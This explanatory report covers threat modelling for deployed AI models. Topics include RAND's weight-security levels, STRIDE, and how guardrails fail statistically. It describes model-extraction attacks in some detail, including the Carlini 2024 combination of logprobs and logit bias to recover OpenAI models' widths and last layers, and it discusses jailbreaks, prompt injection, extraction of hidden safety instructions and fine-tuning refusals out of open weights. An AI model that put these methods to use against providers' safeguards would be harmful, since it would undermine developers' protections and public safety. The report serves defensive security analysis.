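# Threat modelling for deployed AI systems: model extraction, misuse of released models, and guardrail design

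## What a deployed model exposes and what ordinary security covers

Threat modelling means working out in advance how someone could harm a system and what its builders can do about it. It was developed for ordinary software such as websites, operating systems and office networks, and companies that offer AI models to the public now use it for those models too. It fits them imperfectly because a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots and coding assistants, gives outsiders openings that a website does not. People can copy some of its abilities just by sending it questions, a customer with a valid account can use it to cause harm, and anybody can alter it if the developer has published it for download.

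Developers try to prevent harmful use with guardrails and access controls. A guardrail is a technical measure meant to stop harmful output, such as training a model to refuse or filtering out certain answers. An access control is a rule or check on who may use a model, in what form and how much. Much of the evidence on whether either prevents harmful use in practice comes from the attacks, model releases and tests of 2024 to 2026. Much of the system around a model is still ordinary computing, and older security methods apply to it.

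### Four questions and a checklist

A threat model is a structured account of what someone wants to protect, from whom, how it could be harmed, and what they do about it. The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, written by fifteen practitioners and academics, sets out four questions: what are we working on, what can go wrong, what will we do about it, and did we do a good enough job? Tufts University traces the questions to the security engineer Adam Shostack's book *Threat Modeling: Designing for Security*. In *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, Shostack (2024) ends the list with "a good job" instead of "a good enough job", but the weaker standard is the realistic one for AI models.

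An online shop might answer that it is working on a customer database behind a login page, and that a thief could guess passwords. The shop adds a second login step and limits the number of guesses, and a tester then confirms that guessing no longer works. Threat modelling also includes mapping the attack surface, which means all the points where an outsider can act on a system or get something out of it. For the shop, these include the login page, the password-reset form and the staff who answer the phone.

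To help with the question of what can go wrong, many teams use a checklist called STRIDE. Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg created it in 1999, according to an opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine, and Microsoft popularised it. The letters stand for six kinds of attack:

- spoofing, or posing as someone else;
- tampering with data or code;
- repudiation, where a person can deny an action because no record ties them to it;
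- information disclosure;
- denial of service, which makes a system unavailable to its users;
- elevation of privilege, where someone gains powers that the system should not grant them.

An engineer checks whether any of the six kinds of threat could occur in each part of a system. Each kind has a usual remedy. For example, login checks guard against spoofing, logs against repudiation, and encryption against disclosure.

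### What a model is and how people reach it

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explained in 2023 that a deployed model is mostly a very long list of numbers, and that anyone who obtains them and has enough computing power can run an exact replica. Training sets these numbers, called weights, by adjusting them repeatedly until the model predicts its training text well. Someone who has the weights can also train the model further. This is called fine-tuning, and it changes the model's behaviour but costs far less than building a new model.

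Model weights attract thieves because a model costs far more to develop than to run, and a thief avoids paying for the data, research and computing that went into developing it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the American policy research organisation RAND (2024), cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It put the cost of running such a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, a token being a word or a piece of one. Both models are now old, but the gap between development and running costs still matters.

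Training usually happens in stages. In the first, the model learns from an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet, and picks up general abilities along with some that its developer would prefer it not to have. In later stages, people write examples of good answers and rate the model's own attempts, and training moves the weights toward the answers they prefer. The model learns to refuse harmful requests this way, but the harmful abilities may well remain in the model. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that attackers can target these later stages to recover abilities that the developer had suppressed.

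What an attacker can do depends on how the developer deploys the model. Users can reach a hosted model only through its provider's service. Programs send requests and receive answers through an interface, the API. The weights stay on the provider's servers, so the provider can filter requests, keep logs and cut off a user. With an open-weight model, anyone can download, run and change the weights, and no one can recall the model. In the terms of Vassilev and colleagues, the user of a hosted model has "query access", while a person who holds the weights has "model control". Some providers blur this distinction by letting customers fine-tune hosted models through the API, which gives them some control without giving them the weights.

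Filters run outside the model and are usually classifiers, smaller models that check whether a request or an answer is harmful. If the classifier detects harm, the service withholds the answer or ends the conversation. A hosted service can filter requests, answers or both, and users cannot turn the filter off. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a filter alongside the weights, but the person running the model chooses whether to install it.

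Open weights also have benefits. Researchers can study the models, and firms can run them on their own machines without sending private data to anyone. Arguments over release therefore usually focus on marginal risk, the harm that a release makes possible beyond what existing models and other sources already allow. The question has become more pressing because Chinese developers have adopted open weights. Researchers cited in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation* (2026) say this is narrowing the capability gap with the United States.

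### What ordinary security protects

Established security practice covers the conventional systems around a model's weights: customer accounts, servers, company laptops, stores of training data, and the disks that hold the weights. Companies encrypt data in storage and in transit, check files for unauthorised changes, require a second proof of identity at login, install software updates quickly, and give each employee only the access their job needs. Differential privacy, a mathematical technique, can also protect training data by limiting how much anyone can learn about a single record from the model trained on it.

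The theft of stored weights is largely a conventional security problem, and RAND's 2024 study remains the reference point. RAND interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, the information security industry, government and elsewhere, and searched for evidence of each method of theft in real operations. It identified 38 attack vectors in nine categories. Only five are specific to AI, including copying a model through its answers. The other 33 would be familiar to a bank's security department, such as unpatched software, stolen passwords, bribed employees, compromised suppliers and physical break-ins.

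RAND then set out five security levels, each defined by the attackers it should stop.

| Level | Attackers it should likely stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, access logs, basic encryption |
| 2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Access to weights only through software that hinders copying, an insider-threat programme |
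| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers of security |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

One measure at level 4 uses ordinary engineering to take advantage of the size of a leading model's weights, which take up terabytes. Hardware limits how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights, so a thief needs a long time to get a full copy out, and the operator has that time to notice. At a million bytes per second, a single terabyte takes more than eleven days. The experts disagreed sharply about this measure. Some thought output limits were an excellent and cheap protection, while others considered them ineffective and a serious obstacle to legitimate use. The experts also disagreed about how many employees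 should have access to the weights, with some insisting on a figure in the low tens.

In 2024, level 5 was judged "currently not possible", and reaching it would probably take help from national security agencies. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is a first attempt to turn the level into requirements for AI data centres. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends the scheme from weights to know-how, meaning the methods that make a model better. It lists 44 attack vectors and again uses five levels. Know-how is harder to protect than a file because a few lines of code or a short conversation can give it away, so the paper's main remedy is to divide the knowledge among people who each see only a part. According to RAND, the measures at the lower levels largely match good industry practice that most leading developers might already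 follow.

OpenAI and Anthropic appear to be some way below the top security level. On December 4, 2026, the *Financial Times* reported on security reviews of both companies. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026), two people familiar with the matter placed them at or just below level 3. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) puts them below level 3. The sources are anonymous, and the difference matters because a company at level 3 should be able to keep out organised criminals. Either way, the reviews suggest that a determined state could get in. The companies evidently take the danger seriously. In November, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reported that they were recruiting from the intelligence services.

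Weight theft is an unsolved problem, but one of a known type. Defenders know roughly what to build, but building it is expensive, inconvenient and slow. RAND's study did not cover the misuse of legitimate APIs. It also excluded models whose weights are already public, because securing any particular copy then has no value.

### Where it stops

Even if a company reached level 5 and no spy or thief could get to the weights, the model would still answer questions from strangers, because that is the service the company sells.

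A flaw in an ordinary program is in a specific part of the code. In SQL injection, for example, an attacker types a database command into a form field and the database runs it. Programmers prevent this by rewriting the code so that the database always treats what the visitor typed as data and never as a command. A language model has no such separation because it receives instructions and data as one stream of text. Both Vassilev and colleagues and Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* put this weakness near the root of the problem. A model's refusal to help with weapons is also a learned tendency spread through the weights, rather than a line of code. A developer who finds a gap in it can train the model further and test it again, but can't inspect the result the way a reviewer inspects source code.

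Such gaps are to be expected because a model learns its abilities from a vast range of text but learns to refuse from a much narrower set of examples, so it can interpret some requests well that its refusal training never covered. Developers also train models to follow instructions, which can conflict with refusal. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer a request its guardrails should block. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests and is much more serious, because the attacker needs to do the hard work only once.

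Model extraction, which means obtaining a model's abilities or part of its weights by querying it, may not look like an attack. One way to do it is distillation, a common and legitimate technique in which one model is trained on another's outputs. In September 2026, US agencies warned that Chinese companies were using distillation on American models (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*). Each request can be a normal question from a paying customer. The provider can limit the number of queries or look for odd patterns, but CSET pointed out in 2023 that a copyist needs only a relatively small number of outputs, and Vassilev and colleagues caution that motivated, well-resourced attackers can get round these measures. Differential privacy does not help either, because it protects the records in the training data and gives no guarantee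 about the model.

Ordinary access control also assumes that the dangerous people are mostly outside the system. A login page admits only people with permission, who may then do whatever their role allows. With a hosted model, however, a person who asks for help with a crime may have signed up under their own name and paid on time. The provider can verify that person's identity and still learn nothing about the request. Banks have a similar problem with customers who launder money, and they also monitor what customers do as well as checking who they are. The AI provider's problem is somewhat harder, because a bank transfer has a sum and a recipient, whereas a criminal and the person whose job is to repair a software flaw can ask the same question about it.

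After releasing a model's weights, the defender can no longer change them. When someone finds a flaw in ordinary software, the company publishes a fix and users install it. Many users are slow to do so, and RAND gives several examples of old flaws that attackers kept exploiting for years after a fix existed, but the people running old software generally want to be safe. With an open-weight model, the person running the old copy may be the attacker, who has no reason to install an improved version. Any protection must therefore be in the weights at release and survive hostile fine-tuning. Tamper resistance is how much further training or alteration a released model withstands before a guardrail fails.

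Finally, guardrails have a success rate, unlike a permission check, which is either correct or incorrect. The same request can produce different answers, and Microsoft notes that behaviour which occurs once in a million interactions may occur thousands of times a day in a global service. It concludes that the usual practice of multiplying impact by likelihood is misleading at this scale, because a tiny likelihood makes a grave risk look small. It recommends that impact alone should set the priority, while likelihood should shape the response. Rare and severe failures can go to human reviewers, and frequent ones need automatic controls.

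Repeated attempts make a guardrail more likely to fail. If each attempt has a chance *p* of success, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. A guardrail that stops 99.9% of attempts therefore has about a 63% chance of failing at least once in a thousand attempts. Real attempts are not independent. An attacker learns from refusals, which raises the odds of success, while a provider that notices the attempts can close the account, which lowers them. This is a large part of the case for monitoring hosted models, but a provider cannot intervene in this way when the model runs on the attacker's own computer.

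Ordinary security and AI security seem to differ more in how well developers can repair a flaw than in whether protection is certain. A developer can usually close a hole that a tester finds in ordinary software and show that it is closed. After a tester finds a jailbreak, the developer can make it and similar attacks less likely to work, but will struggle to show much more than that. Microsoft describes traditional threat modelling as assuming that risks "can be 100% mitigated", which seems too generous to the tradition. Each of the five levels for protecting weights describes a system that will only "likely" or "plausibly" hold, and security engineers have long added extra layers because they expect some to fail.

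### What attackers want, and what NIST says about stopping them

NIST's taxonomy sorts attacks on generative AI by the attacker's goal. Three of the goals have close parallels in conventional security. An attack on availability disrupts other people's use of the system. An attack on integrity makes the system work against its purpose and produce what the attacker wants, such as a false summary of a document. An attack on privacy obtains restricted information. Vassilev and colleagues include the model's own secrets in this category, so extracting a model's weights or design counts as a breach of privacy even if it reveals nothing about any person.

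The remaining goal, called misuse enablement, is specific to generative AI. An attacker with this goal deliberately circumvents technical restrictions that the system's owner has placed on its use, such as those that prevent it from producing outputs harmful to others. The attack need not make the system unavailable or cause it to leak information. Because the definition presupposes a restriction, getting harmful help from a model with no guardrails does not count as this kind of attack, however bad the result.

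The threat that people discuss most often is probably data poisoning, in which an attacker plants material in the training data so that the finished model misbehaves. The surfaces that matter once a model is in use are mostly different ones:

| Surface | Typical attacker | Asset at risk | Usual defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The API | Someone who queries the model to learn its design, or floods it with requests | The model's weights and design; service for other users | Query limits, less detailed answers, detection of unusual traffic |
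| The outputs | A rival who trains a model on them; a user who wants help with something harmful | The developer's investment; the safety of people who never used the system | Output filters, logging, terms of use |
| Released weights | Anyone who downloads them and fine-tunes the refusals away | The built-in guardrails; public safety | Tests before release, tamper resistance, leaving dangerous material out of the training data |
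| The guardrails themselves | A user searching for a jailbreak | The limits on what the model will answer | Several layers, red-teaming, rewards for people who report flaws |
| User accounts | A thief with a stolen login; a person who signs up in order to misuse the model | Customers' data; permission to query the model | Multifactor login, identity checks, bans |

Red-teaming, in the fourth row, is authorised testing in which people or programs play the attacker. It is the main way to find out whether a guardrail works, since nobody can prove that it does. Modern cryptography often uses methods that are provably secure under stated conditions. Vassilev and colleagues write that no such proofs exist for widely used machine-learning methods. Developers adopt a defence because it appears to work, and a new attack may defeat it.

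Some results, however, limit what any defence can achieve. The taxonomy cites work showing that a model-based detector cannot prevent every impermissible output, and a finding that if a model has any probability of behaving in an undesired way, some prompt exists that will bring the behaviour out. Training that makes the behaviour rarer without removing it therefore leaves some prompt that can still produce it. But attackers may be unable to find that prompt with the effort they are willing to spend. Vassilev and colleagues defend testing on essentially these grounds, arguing that it can close off many routes and raise the effort required beyond what most would-be attackers can manage. They add that organisations with dangerous models may need measures beyond testing.

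A classifier used as a filter adds a layer of defence, but attackers can target it too, and it may fail on the same inputs as the model it monitors. An input unusual enough to get past the model's refusal training may also be unusual for the classifier. The benefit of the filter therefore depends on how different the two are.

A stricter filter catches more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones, an error known as a false refusal. A chemistry teacher whose harmless requests are refused often enough will use another service. Vassilev and colleagues describe a general trade-off between accuracy and resistance to attack. They recommend that researchers report such properties together, because a new defence that improves one but worsens the other is not clearly an improvement. They also caution that common benchmarks are scarce, studies rest on different assumptions, and proposed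 defences often look very powerful until someone tries an attack that their inventors had not foreseen.

They advise people who build on these models to assume that the model will produce malicious output if malicious people can use it, and to design the rest of the system accordingly. For example, a model that reads incoming email should perhaps not also be able to send money. Microsoft similarly recommends minimal permissions, human approval for irreversible actions, and records detailed enough to reconstruct what went wrong. These are old ideas from ordinary security, applied to a component that nobody fully trusts. They limit the damage a misled model can do inside a company's systems, but offer much less protection against a user who only wants to read a harmful answer.

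### Extend STRIDE or replace it?

Security specialists disagree about whether existing methods can be extended to cover AI. The Infosecurity Magazine article argues that they cannot, because STRIDE assumes that software is deterministic and that an attack shows up as the loss of a definite security property. Generative AI is probabilistic and takes instructions in everyday language. The leading example of the problem is prompt injection, in which an attacker uses text to override the developer's instructions to the model. Unlike SQL injection, which exploited a flaw in the code, prompt injection exploits the model's intended function of following instructions in text. A complete fix is therefore unlikely, and security teams can offer only statistical assurances with wide uncertainty.

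The article also recommends newer frameworks. MAESTRO divides an AI system into layers so that a team can see what it has built. ATLAS, from the American non-profit MITRE, catalogues techniques for attacking AI systems. AIDEFEND collects countermeasures, and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework covers continuing risk measurement and governance.

Microsoft, which has more invested in the older approach, argues for adapting it. Its guidance keeps the traditional questions about who the adversary is, what they are trying to achieve and how the system could help them. It adds users' safety and their trust in the answers to the list of things to protect, alongside databases and passwords. It also covers harm without an adversary, such as when a user relies on a confident but wrong answer. In comparing the two kinds of system, Microsoft calls for both traditional and new defences. There is also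 a practical argument for keeping conventional methods, since 33 of the 38 routes to stolen weights are conventional and a team that dropped those methods would leave most of the routes open.

The two sides disagree less than their language suggests. The article that calls the old methodologies insufficient organises all of its new frameworks under the same four questions, so the dispute is about the checklist, which can be tested on specific cases. Information disclosure easily covers extraction, denial of service covers a flood of requests, and spoofing covers a stolen account. A jailbreak counts as elevation of privilege if the withheld answers are treated as a privilege. Tampering fits an intruder who alters the developer's stored weights, but it fits badly when somebody downloads an open-weight model and fine-tunes a copy, which the licence may well permit.

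None of STRIDE's six categories covers a victim who has no connection to the system. STRIDE covers what someone could do to a system, but the worst outcomes of misuse come from what someone does with it. NIST added a goal for this reason, and STRIDE would need a seventh category. That small addition would be enough for listing threats, and a team that already knows STRIDE would probably gain more from it than from learning four new frameworks.

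The last of the four questions changes more. For the online shop, a tester could report that password guessing no longer worked. For a guardrail, the tester should report what share of harmful requests got through, how many harmless requests it wrongly refused, how skilled the testers were, how much effort they made, and when they ran the test. The date matters because, as Vassilev and colleagues point out, an evaluation captures a model's weaknesses at one moment and may underestimate what people with more time, money or luck could find. They therefore suggest testing for as long as the model is in use.

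## Recovering part of a commercial model through its public interface

Model extraction takes several forms. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, give a formal definition of the best-known one. An attacker wants to copy a target model *M*, and can send it prompts but cannot look inside it. Each prompt *x* comes from *X*, the set of all possible prompts, and receives the answer *y* = *M*(*x*). The query budget *B* is the largest number of prompts the attacker can send. After *N* queries, where *N* cannot exceed *B*, the attacker has a collection *D* of *N* prompts with their answers, and uses it to train a substitute, *M′*:

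*M′* = the *m* in *H* that minimises Σ *L*(*m*(*x*), *y*) over all pairs (*x*, *y*) in *D*

*H* is the set of models the attacker could train, and *m* is any one of them. The loss *L* measures how far *m*'s answer to a prompt is from the target's, and Σ adds up the losses over all the pairs. The attacker aims for the model whose answers differ least from the target's on the collected prompts. Legitimate distillation uses the same calculation, but with the target owner's consent.

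An attacker who copies behaviour in this way, as US agencies accuse Chinese companies of doing on a large scale, gets different weights that give similar answers. Zhao and colleagues also count three other attacks as model extraction, though the formula does not describe them well. The first recovers some of the target's actual weights. The second recovers training data, which is possible because models memorise some of the text they learn from. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) cites work that recovered gigabytes of verbatim training text from commercial systems, including ChatGPT. The victim of such an attack may be a person whose email address was in the data. The third recovers hidden instructions, which a developer places ahead of the user's messages. These often contain safety rules, which are easier to get round once an attacker has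 read them.

### The first attacks, on small models

Research on extracting models from commercial services goes back to *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016). At the time, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and a smaller company, BigML, offered to train simple prediction models on customers' data, and some of these services let a model's owner charge other people for each prediction. The researchers trained models in their own Amazon and BigML accounts as stand-ins for a victim's, then extracted copies through the API. Each copy took between 650 and 4,013 queries and at most about 35 minutes to extract, and agreed with the original on every input tested. BigML charged between 10 cents and $5 per thousand queries.

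The attacks worked so well because the services returned a confidence value with each prediction, often to many decimal places. A precise number reveals much more about a model's weights than a label such as "spam". Tramèr and colleagues tested the defence of returning only the label. The attacker then needed up to 100 times as many queries, but still obtained copies that matched the original on more than 99% of inputs for several kinds of model. Rounding the confidence values helped less. For one common type of model, rounding to four or five decimal places did not weaken the attack. Rounding to two or three did, but the attack still worked far better than with labels alone.

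Returning less detail with each prediction made extraction more expensive but did not prevent it, and a commercial thief may care mainly about the expense. When the interface returned only labels, copying a small neural network took 108,200 queries on average, and the researchers were unsure whether a more thorough attack would save any money compared with paying for predictions.

### One layer of OpenAI's models

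Later researchers extracted somewhat deeper networks, but their methods did not work on large language models. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) tried to recover only the last layer. The team included Tramèr and one person from OpenAI, but most members worked at Google DeepMind.

The last layer turns the model's internal state into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the model uses these scores to pick the next token. The internal state is a list of numbers, and its length is called the model's width. Width often increases with the total number of weights, so it gives a rough idea of a model's size, which OpenAI and Google kept secret.

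Detailed outputs can reveal a model's width, *h*, because the last layer calculates many scores from only *h* internal numbers. The scores are *z* = *Wg*, where *g* is the list of internal numbers and *W* is the last layer's table of weights, with *l* rows and *h* columns. The vocabulary size *l* is about 100,000 for GPT-4, while *h* is typically a few thousand, so the scores cannot vary freely. If a model calculated three scores from two internal numbers, every set of scores would lie on one plane in three-dimensional space, and someone who saw enough exact scores would notice this. In a real model the scores occupy *h* dimensions, so an observer who works out the number of dimensions has found the width.

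Carlini and colleagues knew of no commercial API that returned all the scores, but some returned the log probabilities ("logprobs") of the few most likely tokens and let customers set a "logit bias" that makes chosen tokens more or less likely. Both features have ordinary uses, such as keeping unwanted words out of an answer. By combining them, the team could reconstruct the full scores. In early 2024, they tried the attack on five OpenAI models with the company's permission.

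| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Last layer | Cost of the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | Recovered | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | Recovered | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | Not attempted | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | Not attempted | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | Not attempted | $8,000 (estimate) |

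OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were exactly right. The team also compared the two recovered layers with the real weights and found typical errors of 0.0005 for ada and 0.0007 for babbage, compared with about 0.02 for random weights in its tests on open models. The attack recovers *W* only after it has been multiplied by an unknown *h* × *h* matrix, so the researchers had to undo the effect of that matrix before they could compare the weights.

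Carlini and colleagues did not extract the last layers of the three newer models, to protect the weights. They deleted the data from the attack and warned every provider they knew to be vulnerable. OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. Carlini and colleagues do not list the changes, but describe them as similar to the defences they had proposed, such as refusing requests that use logit bias and logprobs together.

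OpenAI had asked the team not to publish the widths of the gpt-3.5 models. In the same month, however, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) reported the same weakness, which they had found independently, and published an estimate in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. Their measurements put the width of gpt-3.5-turbo at no more than about 4,650. They guessed that it was 4,096, because designers usually choose powers of two. They also guessed that the model used around 7 billion weights at a time, like most known models of that width. The guesses may be wrong, but the episode suggests that a provider cannot rely on one team's silence to keep a model's width secret.

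### What the attack did not recover

The last layer is a very small part of a large model. In Meta's LLaMA 65B, an open-weight model with a width of 8,192 and a vocabulary of 32,000, the last layer has about 262 million weights, or 0.4% of the total. The attack on OpenAI's models recovered none of the earlier layers, which perform almost all the computation that turns a prompt into an answer, so what the team obtained was not enough to run ada. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of learning the layer. Their result matters because nobody had previously extracted any precise information about the weights of a deployed model of this type.

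Zhao and colleagues call complete recovery of the weights "impractical" for models with billions of them, but do not explain why. Carlini and colleagues give several reasons. The simple relation between internal state and scores holds only for the last layer, and the earlier layers are non-linear, so the team saw no obvious way to recover those too. Older methods that recovered whole networks relied on very small changes to numerical inputs, but a language model takes tokens. Those methods also cannot handle several standard components of language models, and they need more precise outputs than APIs provide. Language models are also orders of magnitude larger than any network that researchers have recovered whole.

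Zhao and colleagues classify the 2024 attack as copying general behaviour and cite it as evidence that "even billion-parameter commercial systems remain vulnerable". This overstates the result, because the attack copied no behaviour. *JudgeStealer* (2026) more accurately classifies it as extracting a component.

Work since 2024 suggests that even fully recovering the last layer would be hard. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025), in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, estimated what removing most of the remaining distortion would require. At September 2025 prices, the queries would cost about $1,000 for babbage-002, over $150,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo, and over $16 million for a model with 70 billion weights at GPT-4 Turbo's rates. Doubling a model's width multiplies the cost of the queries by a little more than eight and the computing time by 64. For the 70-billion-weight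 model, the computation would take thousands of years with the method they tested, though this is a rough extrapolation from small cases and they could not rule out a faster method. They demonstrated the recovery only on a model with a million weights.

According to *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026), Liu and Moitra showed that an attacker can learn any "low-rank" language model in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows as a fixed power of the problem's size rather than exponentially. *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (2024) describes this class as a generalisation of hidden Markov models, which were the basis of early language processing. This theoretical result does not amount to an attack on a commercial chatbot. Polynomial time can still be far too long, as in the previous estimate, where a polynomial method would take thousands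 of years.

### How much an API should return

In the 2024 case, the researchers used only documented API features to recover part of the weights that access controls were meant to protect. A spending alert would not have helped much, because extracting ada's last layer took up to 20 million queries but cost only $4. The weakness came from a product decision about what customers could see and adjust, and reviewers who considered logprobs and logit bias separately might well have approved both. A threat model for a hosted model should therefore list every number the API returns and every setting it accepts, and cover how an attacker could combine them.

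Each available fix takes something away from customers. Removing logprobs alone is not enough, since Carlini and colleagues could still recover the scores through logit bias, at about ten times the cost. Both teams agree that removing logit bias stops the attack, but customers would lose a tool for controlling text, which a list of forbidden tokens would only partly replace. Adding random noise to the scores could also work, but may make the model less useful.

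Detailed outputs also let customers check on the provider. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) used logprobs to detect unannounced changes to a model. Their test picked up changes as small as a single step of fine-tuning. Running it every hour for a year would cost 14 cents at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 and $332 for two alternatives. A hospital or regulator that approved one version of a model has good reason to want such a test. Finlayson and colleagues (2024) similarly argued that the benefits of exposing detailed outputs outweighed the harm to providers, because knowing a model's width does not help a competitor improve its own model.

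Providers differ on whether to return logprobs. Chauvin and colleagues found that 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many companies' models, returned between 5 and 20 logprobs per token. These included GPT-4.1 and all the available xAI models. Finlayson and colleagues wrote in 2025 that OpenAI was the only major commercial provider still offering logprobs, which does not fit the finding about xAI.

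A sensible compromise would be to return a few logprobs and drop logit bias. The monitoring test needs only the logprobs, and in 2024 Finlayson and colleagues knew of no way to reconstruct the full scores without the bias setting. But logprobs can leak other information. *What do your logits know?* (2026) used the top 20 scores to predict, with better than chance accuracy, details that the query had not asked about. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) considers an attacker who uses logprobs to reconstruct a hidden prompt. A provider whose customers put confidential instructions in their prompts may reasonably decide to return only text.

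A model's behaviour can still be copied when its interface returns only text. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, tested six extraction methods and ten defences under text-only access, using open-weight models in place of commercial ones. No defence worked reliably against every attack it was tested on. Altering the answers to make them less useful for training hindered some methods but barely affected others. Detectors recognised artificially generated questions, but could hardly distinguish a fixed set of natural-looking ones from ordinary traffic. With 1,000 queries, the best substitute models averaged only about 61% on six standard tests, and using 10,000 brought little or no gain in accuracy for the four methods tested at that scale. The substitutes also started from a capable 8-billion-weight model, so much of that score may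 not have come from the target.

Industry guidance now treats the level of detail in a model's outputs as a security matter. *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption*, from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, cites the attack by Carlini and colleagues and advises developers to restrict or obscure logit bias and logprobs. It classes model extraction as excessive use of a service, alongside floods of requests. The category remains on the list OWASP (2026) published in August, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. The heading may lead teams to focus mainly on limiting the number of queries, when they also need to decide how much information each answer reveals.

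## Distillation campaigns against US models, 2024–2026

A competitor can train a model on another model's answers even when the API returns only text. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of doing this to its Claude models on a large scale, and in September US security agencies made similar accusations against six. The companies allegedly did most of the copying through accounts that they or their suppliers had opened, without a break-in. Many of the requests would have looked ordinary on their own.

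### How a skill passes from teacher to student

Distillation uses a capable model, the teacher, to train another, usually weaker model, the student. A developer picks questions that call for the skill it wants, sends them to the teacher, throws out the poor answers and fine-tunes the student to predict the rest. After enough examples, the student tends to handle new questions of the same kind much as the teacher would. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, explains that this works because the answers reflect the teacher's intelligence. The student improves mainly at whatever the developer chose to ask about.

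Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described a small example of distillation in November 2024. They selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with GPT-4o mini, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. Reuters found the paper in a review of more than 300 Chinese documents, published by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction was being able to reuse the answer to an expensive query, which avoids paying the American provider again.

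A student model usually learns more from a teacher's reasoning than from its final answers, because the reasoning shows a method that can help with other problems. Providers therefore restrict access to a model's internal reasoning, and copyists try to get the model to write it out. A developer can also have the teacher score several of the student's attempts at a task, then adjust the student's weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. This form of reinforcement learning can improve a student beyond imitation because the student finds its own solutions.

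AI companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, and academics often train on outputs from other people's models. The dispute is over distillation without permission. OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's terms have a similar restriction. Breaking a company's terms is not necessarily a crime. Reuters reports that distillation is not illegal, although CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* describes the government as accusing Chinese companies of distilling "illegally". Opening accounts under false details is probably a firmer basis for complaint than training on the outputs.

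The term "distillation attack" is itself disputed. In Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, the researcher Nathan Lambert accepts that some Chinese labs hack or jailbreak APIs and that stopping them matters. But he objects to the term because it could damage the reputation of a technique that universities and businesses need in order to spread AI's benefits.

### Sixteen million exchanges with Claude

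Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on February 23, 2026, attributed over 16 million exchanges with Claude, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. All three wanted to copy Claude's skill at agentic work, in which a model carries out a multi-step task with little supervision, or at the reasoning and coding that such work depends on.

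| Company | Exchanges | What it sought, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning; scoring of answers for reinforcement learning; replies to politically sensitive questions that would pass Chinese censorship |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Agentic reasoning and tool use; coding and data analysis; operating a computer; interpreting images |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Agentic coding; using and coordinating tools |

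MiniMax accounted for about four-fifths of the exchanges and DeepSeek for less than 1%, but the number of exchanges is a poor guide to their value. Even DeepSeek had nearly fourteen times as many exchanges as the Shanghai project had examples, and scores from Claude could have been useful to DeepSeek in a different way from answers.

Anthropic attributed each campaign "with high confidence", using IP addresses, request metadata, signs of shared infrastructure and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same actors. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff. It compared the timing of MiniMax's traffic with the company's public product plans, and detected that campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training.

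Anthropic's disclosure is fairly detailed for a company, but outsiders cannot check it because Anthropic described the kinds of evidence it had without publishing the records. It is also easier to identify the people behind an account than to show what they did with the answers. A researcher at a rival lab, for example, might use Claude to write ordinary software. Anthropic inferred that the answers were used for training because the requests were highly repetitive and concentrated on a few valuable skills. That inference seems reasonable given that there were millions of requests.

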